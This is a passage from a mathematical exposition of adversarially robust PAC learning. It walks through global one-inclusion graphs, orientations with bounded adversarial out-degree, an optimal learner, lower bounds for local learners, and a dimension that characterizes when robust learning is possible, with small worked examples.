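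The graph also changes with z. Suppose the training examples are (0.2, +1) and (0.8, −1), and the adversary can move the test input 0.6 to 0.58 or to 0.62. The points 0.2, 0.58 and 0.8 give one path of four labellings, and the points 0.2, 0.62 and 0.8 give another. If we orient the first path towards +++ and the second towards −−−, no vertex in either path has more than one outgoing edge, so both orientations are as good as possible by the 1994 standard. Yet the learner predicts +1 at 0.58 and −1 at 0.62, so it is robustly wrong on 0.6 whatever the correct label is. For thresholds, using the same direction everywhere would prevent this. For a general class, the graphs built from different perturbations can have different shapes, and the 1994 theorem gives no rule for coordinating their orientations.

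### Partial concepts

Building robustness into the hypotheses might avoid these problems. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies hypotheses that may be undefined at some points, called partial concepts. An undefined value always counts as a mistake. A set of points is shattered if every labelling of it comes from a partial concept defined on the whole set. With this definition, a class of partial concepts is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as in ordinary PAC learning.

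Robust realizability can be stated in terms of partial concepts. The corrupted hypotheses of Cullina and colleagues become partial concepts if we read their special symbol as "undefined". A distribution on which some h has robust risk zero is then realizable for the class of these partial concepts.

The two theories also have similar difficulties with proper learners. Alon and colleagues consider the class of all partial concepts that label exactly half of a large set of points 0 and are undefined on the rest. No point can get the label 1, so the VC dimension is zero, and a learner that always outputs 0 makes no mistakes. A proper learner has to guess where the target is defined, much as proper learners in the 2019 construction had to guess where to put their robust mistakes. The learner that works for every partial class of finite VC dimension builds on the one-inclusion graph. The 1994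 bound carries over because this learner only needs the labellings of the n given points that come from partial concepts defined on all n.

The guarantee, however, covers only errors on points drawn from D, and not on perturbations of those points, as Montasser and colleagues point out. In the previous section's example of touching intervals, no point can get both labels from the partial class. The partial class therefore has VC dimension zero, and a learner can label every drawn point correctly without any training data. Yet no finite sample is enough for robust learning, because of the touching points.

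The same distinction matters for linear classifiers with a margin. Alon and colleagues show that if the data lie in a ball of radius R and the two labels are separated with margin γ, the VC dimension of the partial class is of order R²/γ² once the dimension of the space is high enough. A learner can therefore label new draws accurately using a number of examples that doesn't depend on the dimension. But it may still place its decision boundary so close to the data that a small perturbation crosses it. Later work, most recently Zou's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026), has sharpened the sample bounds, but still only for errors on drawn points.

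### A graph whose vertices are data sets

Montasser and colleagues keep the orientation and the exchangeability argument but build a different graph, which they call the *global one-inclusion graph*. It depends only on H, U and n, so it is the same for every training sample and test input.

Each vertex is a data set of n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that is robustly realizable, meaning that a single hypothesis in H assigns the label yᵢ to every point in U(xᵢ) for every i. The examples are unordered and may repeat.

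An edge joins two data sets if they have n − 1 examples in common and the remaining two, (x, y) and (x̃, ỹ), satisfy two conditions:

- Their labels y and ỹ are different.
- Some z lies in both U(x) and U(x̃).

Each such z gives one edge, labeled z. The edge represents a situation in which the learner has seen the n − 1 common examples, receives z, and cannot tell whether z came from x or x̃. Two data sets can share many perturbations and so have many edges between them, and an orientation may point these edges in different directions.

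If U(x) contains only x, an edge requires x = x̃, so it joins two data sets that have the same points and differ in the label of exactly one. The global graph then splits into separate pieces, one for each choice of n points, and each piece is the 1994 graph for those points. With larger perturbation sets, edges also join data sets that contain different points.

The ordinary out-degree is no longer the right thing to count. A single example (x, y) may have infinitely many edges, because U(x) can overlap with the perturbation sets of infinitely many other points and share infinitely many perturbations with each. But the robust loss on (x, y) is 1 whether the classifier is wrong at one point of U(x) or at all of them. Montasser and colleagues therefore count examples:

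- The *adversarial degree* of a data set is the number of its examples that have at least one edge.
- Given an orientation, its *adversarial out-degree* is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge.

Both are at most n. At each end, an edge belongs to the example that moving along it would replace, so an edge between the two data sets above belongs to (x, y) at one end and to (x̃, ỹ) at the other.

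### From an orientation to a classifier

An orientation of the global graph for data sets of size n gives a learner that trains on n − 1 examples. Suppose the training sample is S and the learner has to label z. It doesn't know which x the adversary started from, so it considers all the possibilities:

- P₊ is the set of all vertices of the form S plus (x, +1) with z in U(x).
- P₋ is the set of all vertices of the form S plus (x, −1) with z in U(x).

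Every data set in P₊ has an edge labelled z to every data set in P₋, because the two data sets share S, their remaining examples have different labels, and z is in the perturbation sets of both those examples. A data set in P₊ or P₋ is *dominant* if all the edges labelled z between it and the other set point towards it. The learner outputs +1 if P₊ contains a dominant data set, −1 if P₋ does, and +1 if neither does.

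This rule never gives both labels, because if v in P₊ and u in P₋ were both dominant, the edge labelled z between them would have to point towards both. If exactly one of P₊ and P₋ is empty, every data set in the other is dominant because it has no edges to check, so the learner outputs the only possible label.

There may also be no dominant data set in either P₊ or P₋, for example when each contains two data sets and the four edges between them form a directed cycle. The output +1 is then arbitrary, but the error bound still holds because every data set in P₊ and P₋ has an outgoing edge labelled z, and the adversarial out-degree already counts the example that this edge belongs to.

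Montasser and colleagues prove that, for any H, any U and any n > 1, the learner's expected robust risk after n − 1 training examples is at most M/n on every robustly realizable distribution, where M is the largest adversarial out-degree in the orientation.

For the proof, take any vertex v = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, remove one example (xᵢ, yᵢ), and train on the rest. Suppose (xᵢ, yᵢ) has no outgoing edge, and let z be any point in U(xᵢ). Then v is one of the data sets that the learner considers for the label yᵢ. All edges labelled z between v and the data sets on the other side belong to (xᵢ, yᵢ), so they all point towards v. That makes v dominant, and the learner outputs yᵢ. Since z was arbitrary, the classifier is robustly correct on (xᵢ, yᵢ).

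The learner can therefore make a robust mistake only on an example with an outgoing edge. If we remove each of the n examples in turn, the number of robust mistakes is at most the adversarial out-degree of v. The number may be smaller, because a different data set with the same label may be dominant where v is not.

With probability 1, n examples drawn from a robustly realizable distribution form a vertex of the graph. The robust loss already accounts for every z that the adversary could choose, so whether the classifier makes a robust mistake on (x, y) depends only on (x, y) and the training sample. Before perturbation, the test example is drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, so all n examples are exchangeable. The expected robust risk therefore equals the expected share of the n examples on which the classifier makes a robust mistake when that example is left out of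 training. This share is at most M/n.

Both of the earlier obstacles disappear because the random objects in the proof are unperturbed examples, and z appears only as the label of an edge. One orientation covers all perturbations, and the adversarial out-degree counts every example for which the classifier might be wrong on at least one perturbation.

The two learnable pairs with infinite VC dimension have simple global graphs. When H contains every classifier and U(x) is the whole input space, a data set is a vertex only if all its labels are equal. For n ≥ 2, two data sets that share an example must therefore have the same labels, so the graph has no edges and M is zero. One training example is enough for zero robust risk. When H consists of halfspaces through the origin and the adversary can corrupt all but k features, two perturbation sets overlap only if the original inputs agree on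 those k features. Orienting the edges as in the 1994 graph for halfspaces in k dimensions gives adversarial out-degrees of at most k, so the expected robust risk is at most k/n.

The bound is useful only if some orientation keeps M well below n. Choosing the orientation with the smallest M gives a learner whose sample complexity is optimal up to constant factors.

### A complete case with two examples

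Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the adversary can move an input by at most one step. Then U(1) = {1, 2}, U(2) = {1, 2, 3}, U(3) = {2, 3, 4} and U(4) = {3, 4}. H consists of the five thresholds, from −−−− to ++++. We take n = 2, so the learner trains on a single example. We write 1+ for the example (1, +1) and 4− for (4, −1).

Any two positive examples form a vertex, because ++++ is robustly correct on both, and so do any two negative examples. There are ten data sets of each kind, including those with a repeated example. The only vertex with both labels is v = {1+, 4−}, on which ++−− is robustly correct. In every other pair with different labels, either the two examples share a perturbation or their labels are in the wrong order for a threshold.

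The graph therefore has 21 vertices. An edge joins data sets that differ in exactly one label, so one of its ends must be v. These are all the edges:

| Neighbour of v | Replacement | Labels of the edges |
|---|---|---|
| {1+, 2+} | 2+ for 4− | 3 |
| {1+, 3+} | 3+ for 4− | 3, 4 |
| {1+, 4+} | 4+ for 4− | 3, 4 |
| {1−, 4−} | 1− for 1+ | 1, 2 |
| {2−, 4−} | 2− for 1+ | 1, 2 |
| {3−, 4−} | 3− for 1+ | 2 |

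Ten edges meet at v, but its adversarial degree is 2, because five of them belong to 4− and five to 1+. The other 14 vertices have no edges.

Direct all ten edges towards v. Its adversarial out-degree is then 0, and that of each neighbour is 1. Suppose the learner trains on 1+ and has to label the input 3. P₊ contains {1+, 2+}, {1+, 3+} and {1+, 4+}, while P₋ contains only v. All three edges labelled 3 point towards v, so the learner outputs −1. At the input 2, P₋ is empty because 2 is not in U(4), and the learner outputs +1. The same procedure gives the whole classifier for each possible training example:

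| Training example | Labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|
| 1+ or 4− | ++−− |
| 2+, 3+ or 4+ | ++++ |
| 1−, 2− or 3− | −−−− |

If the data set is v, the learner is robustly correct on either example after training on the other. If the data set is {1+, 2+}, training on 2+ gives a classifier that is robustly correct on 1+, but training on 1+ gives one that is wrong on 2+ when the adversary moves 2 to 3. The learner therefore makes one mistake on this data set, which is consistent with the out-degree of 1.

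Since M = 1 and n = 2, the expected robust risk is at most 1/2, but the actual worst case is 1/4. If all labels are positive and 1+ has probability p, the learner makes a robust mistake only when it trains on 1+ and is tested on a different example, which has probability p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2. Negative labels give the same value by symmetry, and on distributions that mix 1+ and 4− the learner makes no robust mistakes. The bound is loose here because it uses the worst data set, and two random draws are often the same example.

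Directing all ten edges away from v is worse. The learner then outputs ++++ after 1+ and −−−− after 4−, and v has adversarial out-degree 2. The bound becomes 2/2, which guarantees nothing, and the actual worst-case error rises to 1/2, which occurs when 1+ and 4− are equally likely.

When predictions conflict on the edges between v and {1+, 3+}, the adversarial out-degree counts the conflict at both vertices. If all edges again point towards v, except that those labelled 3 are reversed, the learner trained on 1+ outputs +1 at the input 3 and −1 at the input 4. Both inputs lie in U(3) and in U(4), so the classifier is robustly wrong on both 3+ and 4−. The two edges between v and {1+, 3+} now point in opposite directions, which gives 4− an outgoing edge in v and 3+ an outgoing edge in {1+, 3+}.

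## 2022: a learner that is optimal up to a constant factor

Every orientation of the global one-inclusion graph gives a learner whose expected robust risk after n − 1 examples is at most M/n, where M is the orientation's largest adversarial out-degree. Montasser and colleagues choose an orientation that minimizes M. Such an orientation exists even when the graph is infinite, because M is a whole number between 0 and n. Each sample size has its own graph and minimizing orientation, and these orientations together define a single learner, G.

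The main theorem of the 2022 paper shows that G's risk is optimal up to a constant factor. The bound M/n alone does not establish this. It can be loose, as in the example with four inputs, and it does not exclude a different kind of learner with a much smaller risk.

### The guarantee

For any learner A, let err(A, n) be its expected robust risk after n training examples, on whichever robustly realizable distribution is worst for it. The theorem holds for every H, every U and every n ≥ 1:

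err(G, 2n − 1) ≤ 4 · err(A, n) for every learner A.

A can be any procedure, including one designed for this particular H and U with unlimited computing power. Given about twice as many examples, G has at most four times the risk of A, so if A reaches risk ε/4 with n examples, G reaches risk ε with 2n − 1. For example, if the risk of A falls like c/n, A needs c/ε examples to reach risk ε, and G needs fewer than 8c/ε.

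### Turning a learner into an orientation

The proof of the theorem turns an arbitrary learner into an orientation, the reverse of the previous section's construction. This step is immediate in the 1994 setting, where the learner knows all n points and all labels but one. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014), by Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, treats a deterministic learner of this kind as a choice of one end for every edge, so the best learner is the orientation with the smallest maximum out-degree. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) describes a good learner as one that spreads its mistakes as evenly as it can over the possible correct answers.

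In the robust setting, A trains on random draws, and its prediction at z can change from one draw to the next. The proof loses a constant factor when it replaces these varying predictions with one fixed direction per edge, as an orientation requires.

Take a vertex v of the graph for data sets of size 2n, and let D_v be the uniform distribution over its 2n examples. Some hypothesis in H is robustly right on all of v, so D_v is robustly realizable, and the expected robust risk of A after n draws from D_v is at most err(A, n). For the i-th example of v, define

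pᵢ(v) = the probability that A is robustly wrong on (xᵢ, yᵢ), given that the n draws missed this example.

For every vertex v and every i with pᵢ(v) below 1/2, each edge at v that belongs to the i-th example points towards v. This rule may leave some edges without a direction, and those can point either way.

No edge gets contradictory instructions. Suppose an edge labelled z joins v to u, where v contains (x, y) and u contains (x̃, −y) in its place. If the draws from D_v miss (x, y), they are uniform draws from the 2n − 1 examples that v and u have in common. If the draws from D_u miss (x̃, −y), they are uniform draws from the same 2n − 1 examples. In both cases A therefore faces the same random training sample, and it gives z one label. That label is wrong either for (x, y) or for (x̃, −y), so the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 and cannot both be below 1/2. (An example that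 occurs twice in v has no edges. Replacing one copy would leave the other in the same data set as an example with the opposite label and an overlapping perturbation set, and no hypothesis is robustly right on both.)

It remains to count the examples of v that have an outgoing edge.

1. Every such example has pᵢ(v) ≥ 1/2, so their number is at most twice the sum of all the pᵢ(v).
2. The n draws cover at most half of the 2n examples, so by symmetry they miss any given example with probability at least 1/2. The overall probability that A is robustly wrong on the i-th example is therefore at least pᵢ(v)/2.
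3. Added up over all 2n examples, these overall probabilities equal 2n times the expected robust risk of A on D_v, which is at most 2n · err(A, n).

The adversarial out-degree of v is thus at most 2 · 2 · 2n · err(A, n) = 8n · err(A, n), and the same bound holds at every vertex. G uses the best orientation, so its M is no larger than the M of this orientation. Dividing by 2n gives the theorem.

The factor 4 is the product of two factors of 2, one from the cut-off at 1/2 and one from the chance that the draws miss an example. The second can be tightened slightly, because the exact chance is (1 − 1/(2n))ⁿ, which approaches 0.61 as n grows. For large samples, the constant is therefore close to 3.3. The argument also works without doubling the sample. On data sets of size n + 1, n draws miss a given example with probability at least 1/e, and the same steps show that G has at most 2e ≈ 5.4 times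 the risk of A when both use n examples.

The four-input example from the previous section illustrates the construction with n = 1. Let A output ++++ after any positive example and −−−− after any negative one. For v = {1+, 4−}, a draw that misses 4− must be 1+, and A is then wrong on 4−. Likewise, A is wrong on 1+ after drawing 4−, so both probabilities are 1. At the neighbour {1+, 3+}, a draw that misses 3+ is again 1+, but A is right on the missing example, so the probability is 0. The other neighbours work the same way, so all ten edges point away from v. This is the poor orientation from the previous section, with an adversarial out-degree of 2 at v and a worst-case risk of 1/2. The out-degree is below the bound of 8n · err(A, n) = 4.

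The same argument gives a lower bound on the risk of any learner. If every orientation of the graph for size 2n has a vertex with adversarial out-degree at least M, then every learner has a worst-case risk of at least M/(8n) after n examples. In the four-input example this bound is 1/8, half of the 1/4 that G achieves by pointing all ten edges towards v. So the smallest M that an orientation can achieve, which is defined without reference to any distribution or learner, bounds the best achievable risk from above and below.

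### Learners that see U only on the training data

A learner that uses the graph must know U at inputs outside its training sample, whereas the 2019 learner needs to know U only at its training inputs. Montasser and colleagues call a learner *local* if it knows all of H but receives U only as a list of the perturbation sets U(x₁), …, U(x_m) of its training inputs. The 2019 learner is local, and so is adversarial training, which perturbs only training examples. They give randomized smoothing as an example of a practical method that is not local. It labels an input by a vote over randomly perturbed copies, so it uses the perturbation set when it predicts.

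*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) divided methods by when they need U. Randomized smoothing needs it at test time, while the 2019 learner needs it only during training. Locality depends instead on which inputs' perturbation sets a method uses. A learner could compute all its predictions in advance and never use U again, but it would not be local if those predictions depended on the perturbation sets of inputs outside the sample.

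Local learners can do much worse than G. Montasser and colleagues prove this with inputs that come in triples x⁺, x⁻ and z, one triple for each natural number. Every hypothesis in H gives +1 to each x⁺ and −1 to each x⁻. The labels of the z's are free, and H contains every combination of them. For each triple, a separate fair coin decides which of the two outer points the adversary can move to z:

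| Coin | U(x⁺) | U(x⁻) | Label that z needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | {x⁺, z} | {x⁻} | +1 |
| Tails | {x⁺} | {x⁻, z} | −1 |

For a learner with m training examples, let the distribution be uniform over the 6m examples (x⁺, +1) and (x⁻, −1) from the first 3m triples. This distribution is robustly realizable for every outcome of the coin flips, because some hypothesis gives every z the required label.

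The m training examples come from at most m triples, so at least two thirds of the 3m triples do not appear in the sample. A local learner has no information about the coins of these triples, so its label for each z is wrong with probability 1/2. A wrong label causes a robust mistake on whichever of x⁺ and x⁻ the adversary can move to z, and that point has half of the triple's probability. The expected robust risk, averaged over the coins, is therefore at least 2/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/6, so some outcome of the coins gives a U for which the expected risk is at least 1/6.

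This U may depend on m. But at every m, a random U leaves the learner with a risk of at least 1/12 with probability at least 1/11. Some fixed U therefore leaves it with a risk of at least 1/12 at infinitely many sample sizes, so the learner's risk under that U does not converge to zero as m grows.

A learner that knows U everywhere needs no data. It gives each z the label of the outer point that the adversary can move to z. G does this because the graph has no edges. An edge requires two examples with opposite labels and a shared perturbation, but U(x⁺) and U(x⁻) never overlap. The point z itself also cannot appear as an example in any vertex, because Montasser and colleagues let U(z) contain all three points of the triple, and no hypothesis gives all three the same label.

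In the 2019 example of touching intervals, the adversary could reach the middle point from both sides, and no learner could succeed. Here it can reach z from only one side, but a local learner that has not seen the triple can't determine which side. The VC dimensions of H and of the robust loss class are infinite in both examples, so neither distinguishes them. The robust shattering dimension is infinite for the intervals and zero here, so it correctly distinguishes this pair.

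The theorem concerns a single local learner that has to handle every U. It doesn't show that adversarial training wastes examples when the perturbation sets are balls of a fixed radius, as in most experiments. The designer of a method knows these balls at every input before seeing any data, whereas in the construction the perturbation sets of one triple carry no information about those of another. The 2019 failure of proper learners is a separate problem that remains even if the learner knows U everywhere.

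### What "optimal" means here

The theorem compares learners by the number of examples they need on their worst distribution, so another learner may need far fewer than G on an easier one. The theorem also does not account for computation, and G is impractical to compute. By Sauer's lemma, the 1994 graph for n points has at most on the order of n^d vertices, but the global graph can be far larger. For thresholds on 100 inputs and data sets of size 10, it has more than 42 trillion vertices even if we count only data sets whose labels are all positive. With infinitely many inputs the graph is usually infinite, and the proof that a best orientation exists gives no procedure for finding it.

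Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, require both the learner and the classifiers it outputs to be programs. They construct a class that such a learner can learn in the ordinary sense but not robustly, even though the class is robustly learnable if the learner may be any mathematical function. This holds even when a program can decide, for any x and z, whether z is in U(x). In another of their examples, a program can evaluate the robust loss of every hypothesis, but no program can carry out RERM on every sample.

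G also requires more knowledge of the adversary than anyone is likely to have. To label z, it must consider every x from which the adversary could have reached z, including inputs that never occur in the data. The 2021 paper on unknown perturbation sets notes that people often care about "natural" or imperceptible perturbations. Nobody has an exact description of that set for even one photograph.

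Finally, the guarantee bounds only the expected risk, so the learner can still occasionally have large error. For ordinary learning, *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* gives an orientation that meets the 1994 out-degree bound but produces a classifier with constant error on a fraction of samples of order 1/n. The expected error is still of order 1/n, but the orientation does not guarantee small error with probability 1 − δ when δ is well below 1/n. Minimizing the largest out-degree does not rule out such orientations. One remedy is to train G on several separate samples and keep the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes on fresh examples, which multiplies the number of examples by about log(1/δ).

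### Local learners at the VC rate

In 2026, Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri introduced learners that run RERM on random parts of the sample and take a majority vote over the resulting hypotheses. These learners use U only through RERM, which needs only the perturbation sets of the examples it receives, so they can be local. Their robust risk is of order d/n for every U, as in ordinary learning, which appears to contradict the lower bound for local learners.

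The two results are compatible because the hard class has infinite VC dimension. Its hypotheses label the z's in every possible way, and a bound of order d/n gives no guarantee when d is infinite. If H and the inputs include only the first d triples, the VC dimension is exactly d, and the coin argument still works for small samples. With m examples, at least d − m triples remain unseen, so for some U a local learner has expected robust risk at least (1 − m/d)/4. A local learner therefore needs more than d/3 examples to get below 1/6 for every U. The 2026 learners need on the order of d examples for a fixed accuracy, so on this class their sample size is within a constant factor of the best a local learner can achieve.

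G needs no examples for any of these perturbation maps. So whether it matters that a learner is local depends on which of the two questions from the first section we ask. Question (b) asks how many examples suffice for every U. For that question, local learners are as good as any others up to a constant factor, because even ordinary learning requires order d examples in the worst case. For question (a), which concerns a given pair (H, U), requiring the learner to be local can raise the number of examples needed from zero to order d, or to infinity when d is infinite. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe the 2022 learner as minimax-optimal for each pair, and it also matches their own rate. If A is one of the 2026 learners, the theorem shows that G has expected robust risk of order d/n for every U.

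## 2022: the dimension that decides robust learnability

G is the best learner up to a constant factor for every pair (H, U), but some pairs cannot be learned by any learner. To tell which pairs are learnable, Montasser and colleagues studied how the smallest M that an orientation can achieve grows with the size n of the data sets. The pair is learnable if M/n drops below a suitable constant at some n, and no learner succeeds if M/n exceeds that constant for arbitrarily large n. Their dimension is the last n before M/n falls below the constant permanently.

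### The definition

The dimension D_U(H) is the largest n that meets this condition:

The global one-inclusion graph for data sets of size n has a finite subgraph for which every orientation gives some vertex an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3.

A subgraph consists of some of the data sets and some of the edges between them, and its out-degrees count only its own edges. D_U(H) is 0 if no n meets the condition and infinite if arbitrarily large n meet it.

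For thresholds with no adversary, where U(x) = {x}, D_U(H) = 3 although d = 1. For n = 3, the condition requires some vertex to have out-degree at least 1, and a single edge is enough because every orientation directs it out of one of its endpoints. For n = 4, some vertex would need two outgoing edges, but the 1994 orientation never gives a vertex more than one. For any class without an adversary, the 1994 orientation keeps out-degrees at or below d, so n/3 cannot exceed d and D_U(H) is at most 3d. It is also at least d, as shown below, so the new dimension agrees with the VC dimension only up to a factor of 3.

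The definition uses the fraction 1/3 because boosting needs a starting risk below 1/2. For every n above D_U(H), some learner has an expected robust risk of at most 1/3 after n − 1 examples, and boosting can reduce that risk further. A risk of 1/2 would not be enough, since a learner can reach it without any data by tossing a coin between the two constant classifiers. Replacing 1/3 with any other constant strictly between 0 and 1/2 would give the same learnable pairs.

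The condition concerns finite subgraphs, but a learner needs an orientation of the whole graph, which is usually infinite. When n is above D_U(H), every finite subgraph has an orientation that keeps all adversarial out-degrees below n/3, but the orientations of different subgraphs may conflict. Rado's selection principle, a 1949 theorem about infinite families of choices, guarantees a single orientation of the whole graph that, on any finite set of edges, agrees with the orientation chosen for some finite subgraph containing those edges.

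Suppose this orientation gave some vertex an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. One outgoing edge for each example counted is enough to show this, so at most n edges are needed. On those edges the orientation agrees with that of a finite subgraph, so the vertex would have an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3 there too, contradicting the bound for finite subgraphs.

### The theorem and its proof

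In the realizable case, Montasser and colleagues prove that H is robustly learnable with respect to U exactly when D_U(H) is finite. Writing D for D_U(H), they show that the sample complexity lies between

order D/ε and order (D/ε) log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

The upper bound comes from orienting the graph for data sets of size D + 1. The resulting learner has an expected robust risk of at most 1/3 after D examples on every robustly realizable distribution, including any weighting of the m examples in a sample S. So for every weighting, some D examples from S train a classifier that is robustly right on at least 2/3 of the weight. After 1 + 48 ln m rounds of boosting with such classifiers, more than half of them are robustly right on each example in S, so their majority vote is too.

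D examples determine each classifier, so order D log m examples determine the vote. The compression bound from 2019 then implies that the vote's robust risk on new examples is at most of order (D log² m + log(1/δ))/m. One logarithm comes from the number of rounds and the other from the number of ways to choose the examples.

Boosting can treat an example and all its perturbations as one unit, so neither d nor d* appears in the bound. In the 2019 learner, boosting had to weight the perturbations one by one.

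The lower bound also turns a learner into an orientation. Let n = D, and take a finite subgraph in which every orientation gives some vertex an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. Each vertex v is a data set of n examples. For each v, define a distribution that gives one common example probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the other n − 1 rare examples. A sample of (n − 1)/(2ε) draws misses any given rare example with probability at least 1/2.

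Let each of the n examples take a turn as the common one. For a learner A, let pᵢ(v) be the probability that A is robustly wrong on the i-th example, given that the sample missed it, averaged over the turns in which that example is rare. As in the proof that G is optimal, the values at the two ends of an edge add up to at least 1, so we can direct an edge towards v whenever the example it belongs to has pᵢ(v) below 1/2. (Montasser and colleagues fix a single common example for each data set. Averaging over all of them ensures that the choices match at both ends of every edge.)

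If A has expected robust risk r on the worst of these distributions, the probabilities of a robust mistake on the rare examples sum to at most r(n − 1)/ε on each turn. Conditioning on a miss at most doubles this, and averaging over the turns shows that the pᵢ(v) sum to at most 2nr/ε. Every example with an outgoing edge has pᵢ(v) of at least 1/2, so the adversarial out-degree of v is at most 4nr/ε. Some vertex has adversarial out-degree at least n/3, so r is at least ε/12. Reaching a risk below ε/12 therefore takes more than (D − 1)/(2ε) examples, which is the lower bound up to constants. If D is infinite, the argument works for arbitrarily large n, so no sample size is enough.

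### Values for familiar pairs

When H contains every classifier and U(x) is the whole input space, the graph has edges for n = 1, between any (x, +1) and any (x̃, −1), but none for larger n. So D_U(H) = 1, although the VC dimension is infinite.

Suppose H is the class of halfspaces through the origin and the adversary can corrupt all but k features. Then for every n, some orientation keeps every adversarial out-degree at or below k. The condition therefore fails when n exceeds 3k, so D_U(H) is at most 3k.

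The robust shattering dimension dim_U(H) is a lower bound on D_U(H). If H robustly shatters z₁, …, z_k, then choosing the positive or the negative original of each zᵢ gives 2^k robustly realizable data sets. Two data sets that differ only in the choice for zᵢ are joined by an edge labelled zᵢ, so the data sets form a k-dimensional cube with k·2^(k−1) edges. Every orientation directs each edge out of one data set, so the average out-degree is k/2. Some data set therefore has out-degree at least k/2, which is more than k/3, and so D_U(H) ≥ k. When U(x) = {x}, this gives D_U(H) ≥ d.

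| H and U | dim_U(H) | D_U(H) |
|---|---|---|
| The class that defeats proper learners | 0 | 0 |
| All classifiers, U(x) = all inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Two kinds of input, combining the rows above | 1 | 3 |
| Thresholds, U(x) = {x} | 1 | 3 |
| Halfspaces, all but k features corruptible | k | between k and 3k |
| Touching intervals | ∞ | ∞ |

The jump from 1 to 3 in the third row occurs only because a single edge is enough to meet the condition for n up to 3. When a data set contains exactly one input of the second kind, that input can change its label, so the graph has edges at every n, but no data set has edges at more than one example.

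Any known learner also gives an upper bound on D_U(H), because the dimension is at most a constant times the number of examples the learner needs at a fixed small error. Up to logarithmic factors, the 2019 learner gives a bound of order d·d*, and RERM gives one of order v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class. For halfspaces, where d* = d, the 2019 learner's bound is about d² for an arbitrary adversary, and RERM's is about d for norm balls. Montasser proved in 2026 that order d examples are enough for every pair.

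### Is it a dimension or a restatement?

One objection to D_U(H) is that it does little more than restate the best achievable risk in terms of graphs. An expected risk of 1/3 takes at most D_U(H) examples, and a risk below 1/12 takes at least D_U(H)/2, so D_U(H) is close to being the sample complexity at a constant error. It is also hard to evaluate. Verifying a lower bound directly from the definition would require checking every orientation of the subgraph, and even a five-dimensional cube has 80 edges and 2^80 orientations. An upper bound requires a good orientation of an infinite graph. The values in the table were easy to find because the graphs have few edges, contain a cube or reduce to the 1994 graph.

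Montasser and colleagues use the formal definition of a dimension that Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš and three co-authors published in 2019. Under this definition, a dimension is a function that assigns each hypothesis class a whole number or infinity and has the *finite character* property, which means that whenever the dimension of H is at least n, finitely many points and finitely many hypotheses are enough to demonstrate it. For the VC dimension, n points and the 2^n hypotheses that shatter them are enough.

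Some learning problems have no such dimension. The group's preprint, *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), introduced an example. A learner sees random points from an unknown distribution and must choose a finite subset of the domain whose probability is nearly as large as possible. If the domain is the natural numbers, the learner can output every number up to the largest it has seen. On a sufficiently large uncountable domain, every learner fails. But any arrangement of finitely many points and finite sets in the large domain also occurs among the natural numbers. A quantity with finite evidence therefore has the same value on both domains, even though the problem is learnable on only one of them. For the real line, the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, neither prove nor refute that a learner exists.

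Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, found another such problem that is closer to ordinary classification. The learner sees only positive examples, must output a member of the class and may not use randomness. Their class contains every one-point set and every set formed by adding one point from a list b₁, b₂, … to a huge set A. After seeing two different points of A, the learner can output either a one-point set, which may miss most of the target, or A with some bⱼ, which may be the wrong extra point.

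For any finite collection of distributions, some learner succeeds on all of them by picking an extra point that none of them involves. Yet if A is large enough, every learner fails on some distribution. For each sample size, A has an infinite subset on which the learner either always outputs a single point or always picks the same bⱼ. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no dimension of finite character characterizes learnability in this setting, although the class has VC dimension 2.

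In robust learning, by contrast, a lower bound on D_U(H) always comes with a finite collection of data sets such that every learner fails on at least one of them, for sample sizes up to a constant multiple of the bound. The definition of the best achievable risk does not guarantee that such a collection exists, so the graph does more than restate that definition.

Even so, this evidence is harder to check than a shattered set. Showing that n points are shattered takes 2^n hypotheses, whereas the definition of D_U(H) puts no limit on the size of the subgraph. And when U(x) is infinite, evaluating hypotheses at finitely many points can't establish that a data set is robustly realizable. Montasser and colleagues therefore assume that one can also determine whether a hypothesis gives every point in U(x) the same label.

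### The full-degree dimension

Montasser and colleagues expected a simpler dimension to characterize the same pairs, and they proposed one that avoids orientations. The *full-degree dimension* FD_U(H) is the largest n for which the graph for data sets of size n has a finite, non-empty subgraph where every vertex has adversarial degree n. This means that each of the n examples in each data set has at least one edge within the subgraph. Checking a proposed subgraph only requires looking for these edges.

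If U(x) = {x}, the full-degree dimension equals the VC dimension. When H shatters d points, the 2^d ways of labelling them form a cube in which every vertex has full degree, so FD_U(H) is at least d. Conversely, suppose every vertex in a subgraph has full degree n. The n points in any of its data sets are distinct, because a repeated example has no edges. Without an adversary, an edge connects data sets that differ in only one label, so the subgraph also contains the n data sets with one label flipped. These also have full degree, so repeating the step reaches all 2^n labellings. Each labelling comes from some hypothesis in H, so H shatters the n points and n is at most the VC dimension.

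With an adversary, moving along an edge can change the point as well as the label. So flipping two labels and then flipping both back does not always restore the original data set, and a subgraph can have full degree without containing a cube.

One example has eight inputs in a ring, in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃, a₄, b₄. Inputs with an odd index have the label +1, and those with an even index have the label −1. The adversary can move each a to a common point p and each b to a common point q. From p or q it can move anywhere, so they never occur as examples. For each pair of neighbours in the ring, H contains one hypothesis that is robustly correct on those two inputs and not constant on the perturbation set of any of the other six. This hypothesis gives p the same label as the pair's a and gives the other three a's the opposite label to p. It treats q and the b's in the same way.

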